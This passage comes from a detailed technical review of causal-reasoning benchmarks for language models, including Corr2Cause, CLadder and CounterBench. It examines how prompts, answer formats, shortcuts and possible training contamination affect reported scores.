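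A more recent paper, *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, reports much lower F1 scores: 34 for GLM-5.1 and 33 for Qwen3-30B when asked directly, even with their reasoning modes on. The prompt may partly explain this, since Qwen3-32B scored 32.7 when it answered with only "Yes" or "No". However, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 78% and Qwen3-30B only 36%, so the two must have made very different mistakes. The paper also reports a test set of 7,524 questions, which is the number of five-variable questions in the Corr2Cause training set. The Corr2Cause test set has 1,162 questions.

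More basically, the paper's theoretical argument contradicts the Corr2Cause labeling rule. Under that rule, the label depends on the whole equivalence class, so the same premises and claim always get the same label, and training never requires a model to separate a chain (A → B → C) from a fork (A ← B → C). The paper claims that these two structures, which produce identical premises, need opposite labels, and that the usual training methods can't separate such similar cases.

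The proposed remedy is to ask the model questions such as whether C would change under an intervention on A, and to have a program pick the graph that best fits the answers. GLM-5.1 reached an F1 of 93.2 this way. But correlations alone don't determine whether C would change, because it would in the chain but not in the fork, so the model's answer can't replace the missing experiment. The paper also introduces a harder benchmark with up to 24 variables, on which the best system scores at most 86%. The correct answer to every question in it is "no", so a program that always output "no" would score 100%.

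### Inference or following instructions?

If the prompt spells out the algorithm, a good score might only show that the model can follow instructions. This is largely true of PC-SubQ, because the researchers planned the steps, and a model can check whether a link appears in a list without knowing why a collider reveals the direction of causation.

But the model still derives a causal conclusion from the statements it is given. The prompts also help explain a low score. PaLM 2's rise from 30 to 64 shows that it could carry out most of the steps but did not combine them unaided. A short program can run the algorithm without mistakes, which is enough for anyone who only wants the answer. Sgouritsa and colleagues point out that a model could call such a program but would still need to understand the problem well enough to translate it.

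Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar describe the scores from their single prompt as "native" ability, which is too generous, because that prompt names the algorithm and lists its steps. The rise from GPT-4's 29 to o3-mini's 66 combines the effects of a better model, a more helpful prompt and permission to reason before answering. The obvious missing test would give o3-mini the plain question, with no limit on reasoning and no mention of an algorithm. Their results also cover only the original letters and wording, on a benchmark that had been public since 2023. Models that reason at length are less likely than a fine-tuned RoBERTa to depend on phrases such as "a direct one", but the rewording and relettering tests would be an easy way to check.

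### From letters to real scenarios

The hospital example shows that Corr2Cause scores may predict little about performance on practical problems. Severity, treatment and recovery all correlate, and no two of them become independent when the third is held fixed. The PC algorithm therefore removes no links and directs none. Any of the three variables could come first in the causal order, so the correct Corr2Cause answer to "treatment directly causes recovery" is "no". A doctor can do better by using the fact that severity came before the treatment and recovery came after it. A model with a perfect Corr2Cause score would correctly judge that the correlations don't settle the question, but it might not be able to go further, as the doctor does.

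Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn about 200 of their abstract items into everyday stories, and both of the examples they print mishandle the closed-system assumption. In one, ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance form a closed system of two variables. The answer "no" is right, but the explanation is that hot weather might raise both, which a closed system rules out. The correct reason is that attendance could just as well affect sales.

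In the other story, eating junk food and watching television both correlate with obesity but not with each other, and the expected answer is that junk food directly affects obesity. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the story doesn't say that the variables form a closed system. A stressful job, for example, could make people both eat junk food and gain weight. PaLM 2 with PC-SubQ gave the expected answer to both stories. Sgouritsa and colleagues count this as a success, but a more careful reasoner would have disagreed with the expected answer to the junk food story.

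A better way to study the transfer is to keep the statistics fixed and change the setting. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* does this with recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model is given the same statistical relationship with either a practical request or an instruction to examine it "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships". The academic prompt also tells the model to consider causation, so a difference in the responses could come from that instruction rather than the setting. A third prompt, with an academic setting but no mention of causation, would separate the two effects.

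### The same graph written in different ways

Even when a question supplies the whole causal graph, the way it is written down affects the answers. The hospital's graph could appear as three sentences: "Z causes X. Z causes Y. X causes Y." It could also appear as a matrix, where a 1 means that the row's variable causes the column's variable:

| | Z | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
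| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz (*CausalGraph2LLM*, 2024) wrote the same graphs in seven ways, including sentences, a matrix and several computer formats. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, to list a variable's direct causes or effects, the common causes and the *mediators* (variables that pass an effect from one variable to another). Many of the graphs had 20 or 30 variables.

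Scores varied by up to about 60% depending on the format. Mistral's F1 on mediators was 0.21 when the graph was in JSON and 0.46 in either of two formats designed for graphs. The matrix format generally gave the worst results. Models were relatively good at finding direct causes in JSON, probably because the JSON listed each variable's direct causes, so they could copy the answer.

These questions hardly involve causal reasoning, since a model could answer the same questions about a map of one-way streets. But causal tests that supply a graph depend on this skill. Sheth and colleagues also asked whether an intervention on one variable would change another, which only requires following the arrows forward. When the graph was given as a matrix, even GPT-4 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A tester who used only that format might have concluded that GPT-4 couldn't reason about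 interventions, when it may just have misread a large table of zeros and ones.

The models are old, and newer ones are probably better at reading graphs. Small differences can also be noise. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of writing an undirected link with the small model Qwen3-4B and got F1 scores of 32, 33 and 36, but the recall figures suggest that the model found only about four more valid claims with the best notation than with the others. Still, trying a second format takes little work, and a model's score should not depend on the format.

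Variable names matter as well as format. All the models did better when the variables in the Alarm and Insurance graphs had their real names instead of random labels. GPT-4 also relied on prior knowledge when it shouldn't have, listing plausible effects that were not in the Insurance graph it had been given.

### Whether the parts agree with the whole

All the tests so far compare a model's answers with an answer key. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) also compares the answers with each other. If A affects C only through B, then the effect of A on C has to agree with the effects of A on B and of B on C. A model whose answers follow such rules has *compositional consistency*.

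They measure effects by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the chance that an outcome would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. In the hospital's structural causal model, treatment never prevents a recovery, so the PNS is simply the ten-point difference in recovery rates: one patient in ten recovers only if treated. When no cause ever prevents its effect, there is no confounding, and all of X's influence on Y passes through C, the values multiply:

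PNS(X, Y) = PNS(X, C) × PNS(C, Y).

If changing X changes C in 60% of cases and changing C changes Y in 50%, then changing X changes Y in 30%.

The test is a puzzle about eight people at a party. Each of them is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other people are happy. Xinyu's happiness can affect Yasmin's only through Celine and then Daphne, with other guests in between. The model reads how many candies everyone got and says whether, for example, Celine is happy. It then answers again, assuming that Xinyu is happy regardless. The researchers calculated the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from many such answers, so the model didn't need to know the formula. They obtained 1,000 estimates of each quantity and counted a model as correct on it if at least 90% of the estimates were within a tenth of the true value.

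There are four ways to get the effect of Xinyu on Yasmin: ask about it directly, multiply the effect of Xinyu on Celine by the effect of Celine on Yasmin, do the same with Daphne in place of Celine, or multiply the three effects along the path. Of the seven models, only OpenAI's o1 got all four right. The other six never came within a tenth of the true value on the direct question.

When the prompt included worked examples, the products of GPT-4o's estimates for the separate links were correct more than 95% of the time on average, but its direct estimates for the whole path were always wrong. Testing only the links or only the whole path would have missed this difference. In its written answers, GPT-4o sometimes left out one of the causes of a person's happiness or stopped partway along the path without saying so.

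A model's answers can be consistent but wrong if it makes the same error everywhere. For example, if it doubled both the direct effect and the product, the two would still match. But the consistency check needs no answer key, so it could be used on real problems where nobody knows the true effect.

The party puzzle is a single small problem, and Maasch and colleagues present it as a demonstration, not a ranking of models. Some of the errors weren't causal, such as when the Llama models failed at comparing numbers. A model that is slightly unreliable at every step will also fail more often on long paths than on short ones. If each step is right 95% of the time, six in a row are right only 74% of the time. For most of the models, errors did grow steadily with the number of people in between.

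## CLadder and what a high score on generated questions shows

Corr2Cause covers one step of causal reasoning, from correlations to a graph. CLadder, another 2023 benchmark from Zhijing Jin and colleagues, covers all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A program generates each CLadder question by picking a small SCM, a set of probabilities and a question type, writing them up as a short story and calculating the yes-or-no answer.

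Generating the questions seemed to solve contamination. A model may have memorised the 41,748 sample questions that Jin and colleagues published, but not questions that the program writes on the day of the test. The answer key also looks reliable. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the quantities behind 8,365 of the questions, partly with CLadder's own code, and only 60 didn't match.

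The best current models score over 90% on new CLadder questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, an October 2026 audit by Justin Clarke and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argues that such scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. They think the models have most likely seen CLadder data in training and learned the patterns of the program that generates it. Their experiments show convincingly that CLadder has shortcuts, but are much weaker evidence that the best models depend on them.

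### What the questions look like

In one of the questions that Xu and colleagues print, a husband and a wife can each set an alarm clock. The husband's choice affects the wife's, and both affect whether the alarm rings. The question gives these chances of ringing:

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if the husband hasn't, and 24% of the time if he has. Would the husband make the alarm more likely to ring "if we disregard the mediation effect through wife"? This is a question about the *natural direct effect*. To calculate it, we change what the husband does but let the wife behave as if he hadn't set the alarm:

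0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32.

The answer is yes. The *natural indirect effect* instead changes only the wife's behaviour, to what it would be if the husband had set the alarm. It equals (0.24 − 0.74) × (0.54 − 0.08) = −0.23, so the answer to "Does husband positively affect alarm clock through wife?" is no.

CLadder has eight other question types. Four concern association: how likely an outcome is overall (marginal), whether two variables go together (correlation), how two causes of an effect become related once the effect is known (explaining away), and whether a correlation that comes from selecting on a collider means one variable affects the other (collider bias). Three concern interventions: the average effect of a treatment, its effect among people who received it, and whether to compare people overall or case by case (back-door adjustment). The last is a counterfactual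 with fixed rules and no probabilities, such as whether a room would be dark if nobody had blown out the candle.

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions, with 1,200 each for seven of the types. The program can't produce that many different questions for the other three, and back-door adjustment has only 74. All of the stories agree with common sense.

### Comparing the first two numbers

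Many questions about average effects give the chance of an outcome without the treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase that chance. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease gives the right answer almost every time, even though some questions contain as many as seven probabilities. The same method works for questions about effects among the treated.

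In the hospital example, this rule can give the wrong sign. If the question starts with the raw recovery rates, 72% without treatment and 58% with it, the rule implies that the treatment does harm, although it raises recovery by ten percentage points. If the question instead lists the four subgroup rates in the same order as the alarm question, the first two are 80% for untreated mild cases and 40% for untreated severe cases. The rule then compares mild cases with severe ones and again implies harm. It gives the right answer only if the question lists both rates for mild cases first, 80% without treatment and 90% with it.

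Comparing two numbers is sometimes the correct method. If nothing affects both the treatment and the outcome, the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people is the causal effect. Checking the graph for this condition before making the comparison is the step that requires causal reasoning. Because comparing the numbers almost always gives the right answer to CLadder's questions about average effects, a high score on them can't show whether a model made that check.

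Models also don't need to have seen CLadder to use this rule, since comparing the treated with the untreated is what most people would do if they had never heard of confounding. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was trained almost entirely on text older than CLadder, got 98.5% of the average-effect questions right. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model that Clarke and colleagues chose because it had probably not seen CLadder, got 97.3%.

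Clarke and colleagues found other regularities by reading CLadder's code. The answers to collider-bias questions depend only on the wording, not the numbers. "Does X affect Y" is always no, and "does X not affect Y" is always yes. They also treat the graph X → V ← Y as a shortcut because it fixes the answer to any question about X's effect on Y. That seems too strict, since a model that answers correctly because no arrows lead from X to Y is doing the kind of reasoning the test is meant to measure.

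### Simple models that do well

To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. Its inputs excluded the question's text and included only features such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether phrases like "less likely" appeared. It answered 87% of questions held out from training correctly, which they describe as roughly comparable to current language models.

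The overall figure averages over large differences between types of question. The table compares the random forest with GPT-4 from June 2023 and with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

| | Random forest | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 97% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Effect among the treated | 99% | 74% | 82% | 89% |
| Marginal | 94% | 63% | 83% | 99% |
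| Correlation | 90% | 63% | 71% | 94% |
| Explaining away | 92% | 73% | 97% | 98% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 63% | 57% | 95% |
| Back-door adjustment | 62% | 38% | 82% | 92% |
| Direct effect | 81% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Indirect effect | 82% | 64% | 79% | 93% |
| Fixed-rule counterfactual | 49% | 67% | 70% | 94% |
| All questions | 87% | 71% | 81% | 95% |

The random forest did no better than guessing on the fixed-rule counterfactuals, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94%. So the random forest's features can't explain GPT-5.5's score on these questions.

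Collider bias questions are an even bigger problem for the audit's conclusion. They have the simplest pattern in the dataset, and the random forest learned it perfectly. A language model that had learned CLadder's patterns should have picked this one up early. But GPT-5.5 scored only 57% on these questions without reasoning, and even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored only 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 70%.

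On questions about effects among the treated, the three models with reasoning all scored between 88% and 89%, ten points below the random forest. Such similar scores suggest that the models share a mistake, or that part of the answer key is wrong. Comparing the models' wrong answers could show which explanation is right.

Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on the published questions and tested them on the new ones. The models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. All scored over 80% after 2,000 examples and over 94% after 16,000. They learned at about the same rate even though the largest has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were learning surface patterns. That is a reasonable guess, since the training data contained only questions and one-word answers, with no working. The experiment shows that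 a model could reach 94% through exposure to CLadder, but not that GPT-5.5 did.

In CLadder's "easy" questions, each story has a usual direction of effect, so a model that recognised the story could often guess the answer. The "hard" questions reverse these directions. In the audit's appendix, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94% on both, and about the same on published questions with nonsense words. It can't have been relying much on what usually happens in each story, though it could still have been comparing probabilities.

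### Whether the models have seen CLadder

CLadder scores rise with a model's release date, from a little above chance for early models to over 90% for the latest. Clarke and colleagues think newer models probably learned from the many public copies of the data. But newer models are also better at arithmetic, reading and nearly everything else, so improved general ability could also explain the rise.

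The audit's results suggest that CLadder scores depend a good deal on ability. GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, scored 67%, below the 71% of the 2023 version of GPT-4, even though CLadder had much more opportunity to enter Luna's training data. Turning on reasoning also raised the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 15, 13 and 9 points. The two modes of a model presumably share most of their training data, so exposure to CLadder is unlikely to explain these gains. Working through the problem is a more natural explanation, although some of the extra work may just be arithmetic.

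There is little direct evidence of exposure. According to the audit, a 2025 paper on CausalARC, a set of grid puzzles based on SCMs, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style output without being asked. But in *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, a January 2026 summary of work with the same puzzles, Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli report that the unrequested output was "ARC-style input/output". ARC is the puzzle collection that CausalARC extends and is unrelated to CLadder. If both papers describe the same behaviour, it suggests training on ARC-like puzzles instead.

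Still, at least one recent model has probably seen some CLadder data, since more than 20 other studies have used it. Models can also learn the style of a generated test without seeing any of its questions. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) describes making training data by copying the construction method of another causal test set. It remains unknown how much such exposure adds to a score.

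### Deleting the graph and the numbers

If models were reasoning from the causal graph, removing it should lower their accuracy. Clarke and colleagues tested this by deleting the sentences that state the graph, the opening sentence that rules out unmentioned causes, or both. Across five leading models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They conclude that models barely use this information.

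However, the remaining text often reveals the graph. The alarm question lists the chance of ringing for each combination of the husband's and wife's choices, so both must affect the alarm. It also lists the chance that the wife sets the alarm for each choice by the husband, so the arrow runs from husband to wife. The question also mentions an effect "through wife". A model can infer much of the rest from common sense, because all of the stories in this test are realistic. The marginal and correlation questions, about a quarter of the set, can be answered without a graph, using only probability theory.

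A better test would keep the numbers the same and change the causal graph, as when blood pressure after the dose replaces severity in the hospital example.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted either the first probability in each question, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, because the answer could no longer be calculated, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that.

But a yes/no answer can often survive the loss of a number. Without the 8% in the alarm question, the direct effect is still at least

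0.26 × (0.41 − 1) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.08,

so the answer is yes whatever the missing number was. Without the 54%, the answer is yes unless the missing number was about 98% or higher. A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore do better than chance on the shortened questions.

Collider bias, back-door adjustment and fixed-rule counterfactual questions don't require probabilities, and they make up 15% of the set. A model that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would score 57%. Common sense can also help when every number is removed. For example, a model can often guess correctly from the fact that blowing out a candle makes a room darker. This takes causal knowledge but no exposure to CLadder. Repeating the experiment with nonsense words would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from such knowledge.

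These results show that CLadder's realistic questions don't separate inference from knowledge. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that, because CLadder is a closed test, it doesn't check whether a model can tell when the evidence is insufficient. The shortened questions could test this if models were allowed to answer "cannot be determined".

Xu and colleagues changed the numbers instead of deleting them. They added a sentence that replaced one probability with another and recalculated the answer. Accuracy fell by about 20% for the best GPT, Llama and Phi models they tested. In both of the paper's examples, though, the answer stays the same, so a model that ignored the new number and answered the old question would still be right. One of the added sentences is also hard to follow ("given that alarm did not set by husband alarm set by wife"), and the models had to answer with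 only yes or no, so confusion may explain as much of the drop as memorisation does.

### Removing single words

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed one token at a time from a set of marginal questions and gave each version to GPT-5.2 100 times. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but it was almost always wrong when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

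No sound method of answering would behave like this. But the results appear to come from GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off. In that mode it got 75% of marginal questions right, compared with 99% when it could reason first. A marginal question requires a weighted average of several percentages. A model that must answer immediately may guess roughly, and a small change in wording could easily flip its answer. Marginal questions also involve no causal inference, so the experiment mostly shows how fragile the model's arithmetic is when it can't reason first. Rerunning it with reasoning on would be more informative.

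### The fall to chance on CounterBench

The audit's last experiment used a different benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,200 counterfactual questions, half with the answer yes and half no. Each describes between five and nine events with invented names, linked by fixed rules. In one, Nuv causes Druk, the *absence* of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk is enough to start a chain that ends in Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and causes Skrim, which starts the chain to Wrox. A model that applies the rule that removing a cause always removes the effect will answer no.

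Commercial models that did well on CLadder scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, about what they would get by guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that performance on CLadder doesn't generalise.

These scores came from prompting for a one-word answer. Chen and colleagues had already found that the choice of prompt greatly affects scores on their benchmark. They compared an ordinary prompt with CausalCoT, from the CLadder paper, and CoIn, their own method. CausalCoT has the model write down the graph and derive a formula. CoIn includes worked examples and has the model list the known facts, apply the hypothetical change, work out each event in turn and check the result.

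| | Ordinary prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 49% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 76% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 71% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 74% | 92% |

GPT-4o scored 52% in the audit but 89% with CoIn, a prompt that leads it through the steps, so a score near 50% isn't the limit of what the model can do on these questions. CoIn supplies the procedure, though, much as PC-SubQ did for Corr2Cause. CoIn also raised accuracy on CLadder's own counterfactual questions from 64% to 79%. For comparison, two PhD students who specialise in causal inference averaged 98% on a sample of 200 CounterBench questions, which took them four hours.

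The one-word prompt doesn't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 50% and 52% in the audit even with reasoning turned on, which let them think before giving their one word. On CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals, which are very similar but usually shorter, they scored 94% and 93%. It is hard to believe that such strong models can't follow a chain of nine events when the much older GPT-4o can. A model that gives the same answer to every question would score exactly 50%, and Chen and colleagues saw several models answer this way. The audit doesn't report how often each model answered yes, which would be the first thing to check.

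The results from the audit's simple models give another reason to doubt its conclusion. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% on CounterBench. If the patterns it learned were peculiar to CLadder's program, they should not have helped with questions from another program. The score is even more surprising because the forest had scored 49% on CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals, the type closest to CounterBench. The audit doesn't identify which features carried over. Whichever they were, a classifier can score 79% on CounterBench from surface features, so CounterBench has shortcuts of its own and is a poor test of whether a model reasons without them.

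Training on 4,000 CLadder examples also raised the four open models' scores on CounterBench, from 50–51% to 59–72%. If exposure to CLadder explained the commercial models' high CLadder scores, one would expect them to show some of the same benefit on CounterBench, but they show none. Clarke and colleagues conclude that these models are not using the same transferable features as the random forest. This leaves their CLadder scores unexplained, which is a weaker result than the audit's main claim.

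### Why an earlier check missed the shortcut

Two years before the audit, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues looked for shortcuts in 19 benchmarks, including CLadder (*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, 2024). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They trained classifiers to predict the right answers from single words, pairs of words and measures of readability. On nine of the 19 benchmarks, the classifiers' agreement with the answer key exceeded a low threshold. According to the audit, CLadder was among the least vulnerable.

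The two studies tested for different patterns. A classifier that counts words can register that "54%" appears in a question, but not that the first number is larger than the second. It also adds up the evidence from each feature separately, while the two-number rule depends on a combination of features. A larger second number means yes if the question asks about an increase and no if it asks about a decrease, so neither feature predicts the answer without the other. The audit's random forest could combine them. Pacchiardi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, and set their threshold at 0.2. If the answers are evenly split between yes and no, the random forest's 87% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74.

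Pacchiardi and colleagues also compared how well language models did on the questions that the classifier got right and the ones it got wrong, which the audit didn't do. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral did somewhat better on the questions that the classifier got right. The researchers call this evidence inconclusive, partly because those questions may be easier. Clarke and colleagues could run the same comparison within each type of CLadder question. If GPT-5.5 did just as well on the questions that the random forest gets wrong, it would be hard to argue that the model relies on the same shortcuts.

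### Marking the formula instead of the answer

A yes/no answer reveals little, so another option is to mark the steps that lead to it. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program called DoVerifier. It takes the causal expression a model writes for a CLadder question and searches for valid steps that turn it into the expression in the answer key.

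The steps come from probability theory and from Pearl's *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. One rule permits replacing P(Y | do(X)) with P(Y | X) if X and Y would be independent once all arrows out of X were removed. In the hospital example, X and Y would still be linked through severity, so the rule doesn't apply. It would apply if doctors assigned treatment by coin toss. The two-number shortcut amounts to making this replacement without checking the graph, and DoVerifier could catch the error if a model wrote that step down.

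Replacing exact matching against the key with DoVerifier raised the share of expressions marked correct from 58% to 94% for Mistral-7B and from 88% to 90% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model got only 56% of the yes/no answers right in the audit. The two studies used different prompts and questions, but the gap suggests that this small model can often express a causal question correctly and still fail to calculate the answer.

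Writing P(Y | do(X)), though, may involve little more than translating the question into symbols. He and colleagues define expressions as single conditional probabilities, which excludes weighted sums such as the formula that gave 70% and 60% for the hospital. A model has to account for the confounder when it chooses that formula, so a verifier that covered it would be a much better test.

### Three remedies and their costs

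Clarke and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid these problems. One is to write a program whose patterns match those in the real world, so that a model that learned them would have learned something useful. They doubt this is possible without drawing questions directly from real systems, which would bring back the difficulties of earlier tests: models may have read about the systems, and for many of them nobody knows the true effect of an intervention.

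Another option is to keep the program and all of its questions secret. Clarke and colleagues note that evaluations of statistical methods for causal inference have done this with some success. Secrecy would keep models from being trained on the questions, but it would also keep outsiders from finding mistakes. The auditors found the fixed collider-bias answers by reading CLadder's public code. A secret benchmark with the same flaw could produce misleading scores for years unless its owners gave independent auditors access. The owners would also have to keep the questions from the companies whose models they test, which is difficult when the models run on those companies' computers.

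The third remedy is to publish the score of a simple model, trained on the public data, next to every language model's score. This takes little effort, so there is little excuse for omitting it. But the comparison depends on which features the simple model uses, and one that only counted words would have made CLadder look sound. Scores also need to be reported by question type, since the random forest's 87% overall includes 100% on collider bias and 49% on fixed-rule counterfactuals.

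A different answer format would make it easier for a model to beat such baselines through causal reasoning. In CausalARC, the model has to predict a whole grid of coloured cells after an intervention, and Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli count an answer as correct only if every cell is right. Guessing almost never works, and a yes-or-no classifier can't do the task. But a model can reason correctly about the intervention and still fail because of one wrong cell.

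## Renamed variables and stories that contradict common knowledge

CLadder's realistic stories test causal inference and background knowledge together. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the causal problem fixed and changing only the variable names or the story. If accuracy falls when "smoking" becomes "X1", the model was presumably relying on associations with smoking learned in training. A drop on a story in which a stressful job makes someone happy presumably reflects a learned association between stress and unhappiness.

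This reasoning works only if the text contains everything needed for the answer. If a question about the hospital leaves out the causal arrows, for example, even a perfect reasoner should do worse without the variable names.

### Replacing "smoking" with X1

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, applied the method to CLadder. Their program replaces each variable's name with a numbered placeholder and keeps the causal wording. The graph, the probabilities and the question stay the same, so the correct answer does too, and a reasoner that uses only those three must give the same answer to both versions. Yu and Zhou therefore attribute any drop in accuracy to the loss of the original names.

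The test used 1,500 CLadder questions with everyday names, 500 from each level of the causal hierarchy. Five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, received both versions of each question.

| | Original names | Placeholders | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| – average effect | 72.0% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| – collider bias | 58.5% | 50.8% | 7.7 |
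| – back-door adjustment | 53.1% | 48.3% | 4.8 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Nine larger models, from 70 billion to about a trillion parameters, lost 6.7 points on average on the interventional questions. Yu and Zhou say that increasing model size does not close the gap.

Yu and Zhou also sorted the small models' interventional results by topic. After renaming, scores fell by 21.3 points on vaccine stories and 12.1 on smoking stories, but rose by 8.8 on water stories and 4.4 on orange stories. They attribute this to models having strong causal beliefs about vaccines and smoking but not about water. However, CLadder's water story is about cholera and its orange story is about scurvy, and both causal relations are very well known. The figures are also noisy. The 500 questions are spread across a few dozen stories, so a typical topic may have only 15 or 20 questions, and the drop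 on vaccine stories varied widely between models.

### Scores that had no room to fall

The models scored 50.8% on association questions with the original names, about what they would get by guessing. Harder wording can't lower a guesser's score, so the score would stay flat whether or not the placeholders did any harm. The flat result therefore doesn't rule out a general explanation, such as placeholders making any question harder to read, although Yu and Zhou argue that it does.

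The same problem affects Yu and Zhou's main control, which uses CLadder questions with invented words in place of the variables. Replacing those words with placeholders left the average interventional score almost unchanged, which they take as evidence that only meaningful names matter. But three of the five models were already near chance on the invented words. Of the other two, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every question and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92%, so they had mostly stopped distinguishing between questions.

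Original scores were within five points of chance (50%) on seven of CLadder's ten question types. The models did clearly better than chance mainly on questions about average effects, and those questions account for about 60% of the interventional drop. Low starting scores may also explain why scores fell less on counterfactual questions than on interventional ones. Yu and Zhou attribute this difference to how the questions are built.

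The comparison by size also changes if we count only accuracy above 50%. On interventional questions, the small models lost 7.6 of their 11.8 points above chance, keeping roughly a third, while the larger models lost 6.7 of 14.2, keeping about half.

### One-word answers

Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, so none of these models could write down a formula or do arithmetic before answering. The drop therefore shows that names influence a model's immediate answers, but it doesn't show what the model can do when it works through the problem.

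Prompts that asked models to show their working were also a poor test. The CausalCoT prompt allowed 256 tokens, and nearly half of the responses contained no readable yes or no. Yu and Zhou counted these as wrong, which gave an average score of 31%. Five worked examples helped Qwen2.5-14B a great deal. It reached 72% on the renamed questions, compared with 64% on the originals under the ordinary prompt. But the examples might only have taught it to compare the first two probabilities, a shortcut that *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* found and that works equally well with placeholders. So a model whose score doesn't drop after renaming may still not be reasoning causally.

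DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model that Yu and Zhou tested, lost 3.2 points, less than half the average loss for the larger models. About a fifth of its responses had no usable answer, so this figure is rough.

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) provides better evidence. It tested two open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions in a CLadder dataset. Some questions use ordinary names for the variables, some use invented words, and some include an unrelated concept, as in "ear shape affects lung tar deposits".

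| | Ordinary | Invented words | Against common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 62.3% | 63.1% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 83.1% | 84.7% |

The two reasoning models' scores barely depend on the names. Their prompt included the steps of a causal analysis and a warning that answers might defy common sense, so it's unclear how they would do without that help. They may also have seen CLadder in training. The columns contain different questions, whereas Caliper compares two versions of the same question. The benchmark version matters too, and on an earlier release, GPT-4 scored 5.3 points lower with invented words than with ordinary names, according to Jin.

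### Placeholders that change the question

The invariance argument is sound for the formal model behind each question, but language models are given the text, which the renaming program sometimes damages. In one of Yu and Zhou's examples, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do. The original question is whether drinking coffee makes ringing more likely. The renamed question is about "X2 coffee", but the percentages still refer to people who "drink coffee", and the text doesn't define X2 as drinking.

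In another example, the program turns the phrase "drug treatment" into "X1 X2", then reuses X1 for a separate variable, the drugs that patients actually take. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases are ungrammatical but think grammar can't be the main cause, because the drop is concentrated in certain question types and topics. But damaged wording could also be concentrated there, and they don't report how many questions it affects. They chose these examples for their unusually large drops in confidence, so most questions are probably cleaner.

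A third example fits their account much better. Patients assigned a drug treatment are less likely than others to have a sister (8% against 48%) and more likely to have low cholesterol (76% against 71%). Would having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol? If the assignment affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister, as this absurd story assumes, the effect is

(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125,

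so the answer is no. Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" with 99% confidence when it saw the original, and "yes" with 55% confidence after the renaming. It may have got the original right only because it knew that sisters don't affect cholesterol. Without that knowledge, it could have followed the rise from 71% to 76%.

### Taking the nouns out of everyday questions

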